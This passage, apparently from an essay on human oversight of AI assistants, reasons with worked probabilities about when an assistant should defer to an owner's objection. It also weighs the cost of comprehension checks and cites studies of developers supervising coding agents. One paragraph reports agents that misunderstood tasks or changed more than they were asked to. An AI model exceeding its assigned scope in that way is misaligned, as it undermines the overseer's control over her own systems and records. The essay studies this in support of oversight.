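The assistant can also underestimate how much the owner understands. In the first example, she approves 90% of the plans she understands and 60% of those she doesn't, so a refusal lowers the chance that she understands from 50% to 20%. An assistant that used only these figures would treat every disagreement as a sign of confusion.

But the owner may refuse because she knows the tax office has just asked for the old records, and she can be right about this without understanding databases. Deferring to her gives her judgement weight on a question where she may be better informed. Testing whether she understood the plan doesn't measure how much she knows about that question.

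Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a plan is good, and that a good plan would save the owner ten minutes while a bad one would waste five hours of her time. Going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance that the plan is bad is below 10/(10 + 300), or 3.2%. The assistant puts that chance at 1%, so going ahead seems worthwhile until the owner objects. If she objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, her objection raises the chance that the plan is bad to 3.9%, and the assistant should stop. If it wrongly believed that she objected at random, its estimate would stay at 1% and it would go ahead.

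In this example, the assistant would be right to stop even though the plan is still probably good. The calculation also leaves out her authority over her own records. Her refusal withdraws permission, so the assistant isn't entitled to go ahead, however little it thinks she knows. If she agrees to a plan that the assistant doubts she understands, it has reason to ask her more before acting.

Overseers often know things that the AI has missed. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had been asked to. Developers have an advantage in the first and last cases because they know what they meant. The survey relies on developers' own accounts, so it can't show how often they were right to intervene.

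An assistant can also defer too much. If the owner says the records are backed up every night, she may have seen last night's backup or be repeating what a former employee told her. Asking "Have you seen a recent one?" checks the basis for her claim without testing whether she understands the plan. If she objects to the plan, asking "Is there something about these records I should know?" is more useful than explaining it again, because her answer can reveal facts and goals the assistant doesn't know about. The question also gives her a chance to mention a misunderstanding.

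### Burden, condescension and routine

Comprehension checks take time, and many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already found supervising AI mentally demanding, although most said that agents had reduced their workload. An overseer who approved 50 actions a day would spend 100 minutes on two-minute checks. If only two of those actions were hard to reverse, checking just those would take four minutes. The time that checks take is therefore a reason to choose carefully which actions to check, rather than to skip checks altogether.

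Being asked to explain a plan back can also feel insulting, especially to an expert. The assistant can soften this by presenting the question as a test of its own explanation, which is partly true, since a wrong answer may mean it explained badly. It can also ask everyone the same question before certain irreversible actions, so that nobody wonders why it doubted them. An expert who still prefers to skip the question could do so by showing that she knows the relevant fact, for example by mentioning in her instructions that archived records won't appear in searches.

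The objection that checks will become routine is harder to answer, because informed consent has often become routine. According to *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*, researchers often reduce it to reciting the written document. Overseers could likewise learn the expected answer or get it from a chatbot. If 80% of people who didn't understand a plan could pass the check, a pass would raise the chance that the overseer understands from 60% to only 63%, so the assistant would learn almost nothing for the time the overseer spent.

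Fewer and more specific questions should stay reliable for longer. The answer to a question about what will happen to a particular customer's record is different each time, so the overseer can't memorize it. Timing may matter too. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain. If attention does fade this quickly, a check just before a risky action will help more than a warning at the start of the day.

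Some people would deny that an overseer needs to understand what she approves. A patient in an emergency may have no time to learn about a treatment, and people reasonably hire accountants so they don't have to learn tax law. Eleven of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed were more comfortable leaving programming to an LLM when a task was less critical, less complex or easy to verify.

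The owner doesn't need to know how an archive works to tell the assistant to look after the database however it thinks best, which is a fair objection to demanding full understanding. But she does need to know what she could lose. If she would object to old customers disappearing from her searches, her general permission is weak evidence that she accepts that result, and the assistant should ask her about it before deleting anything.
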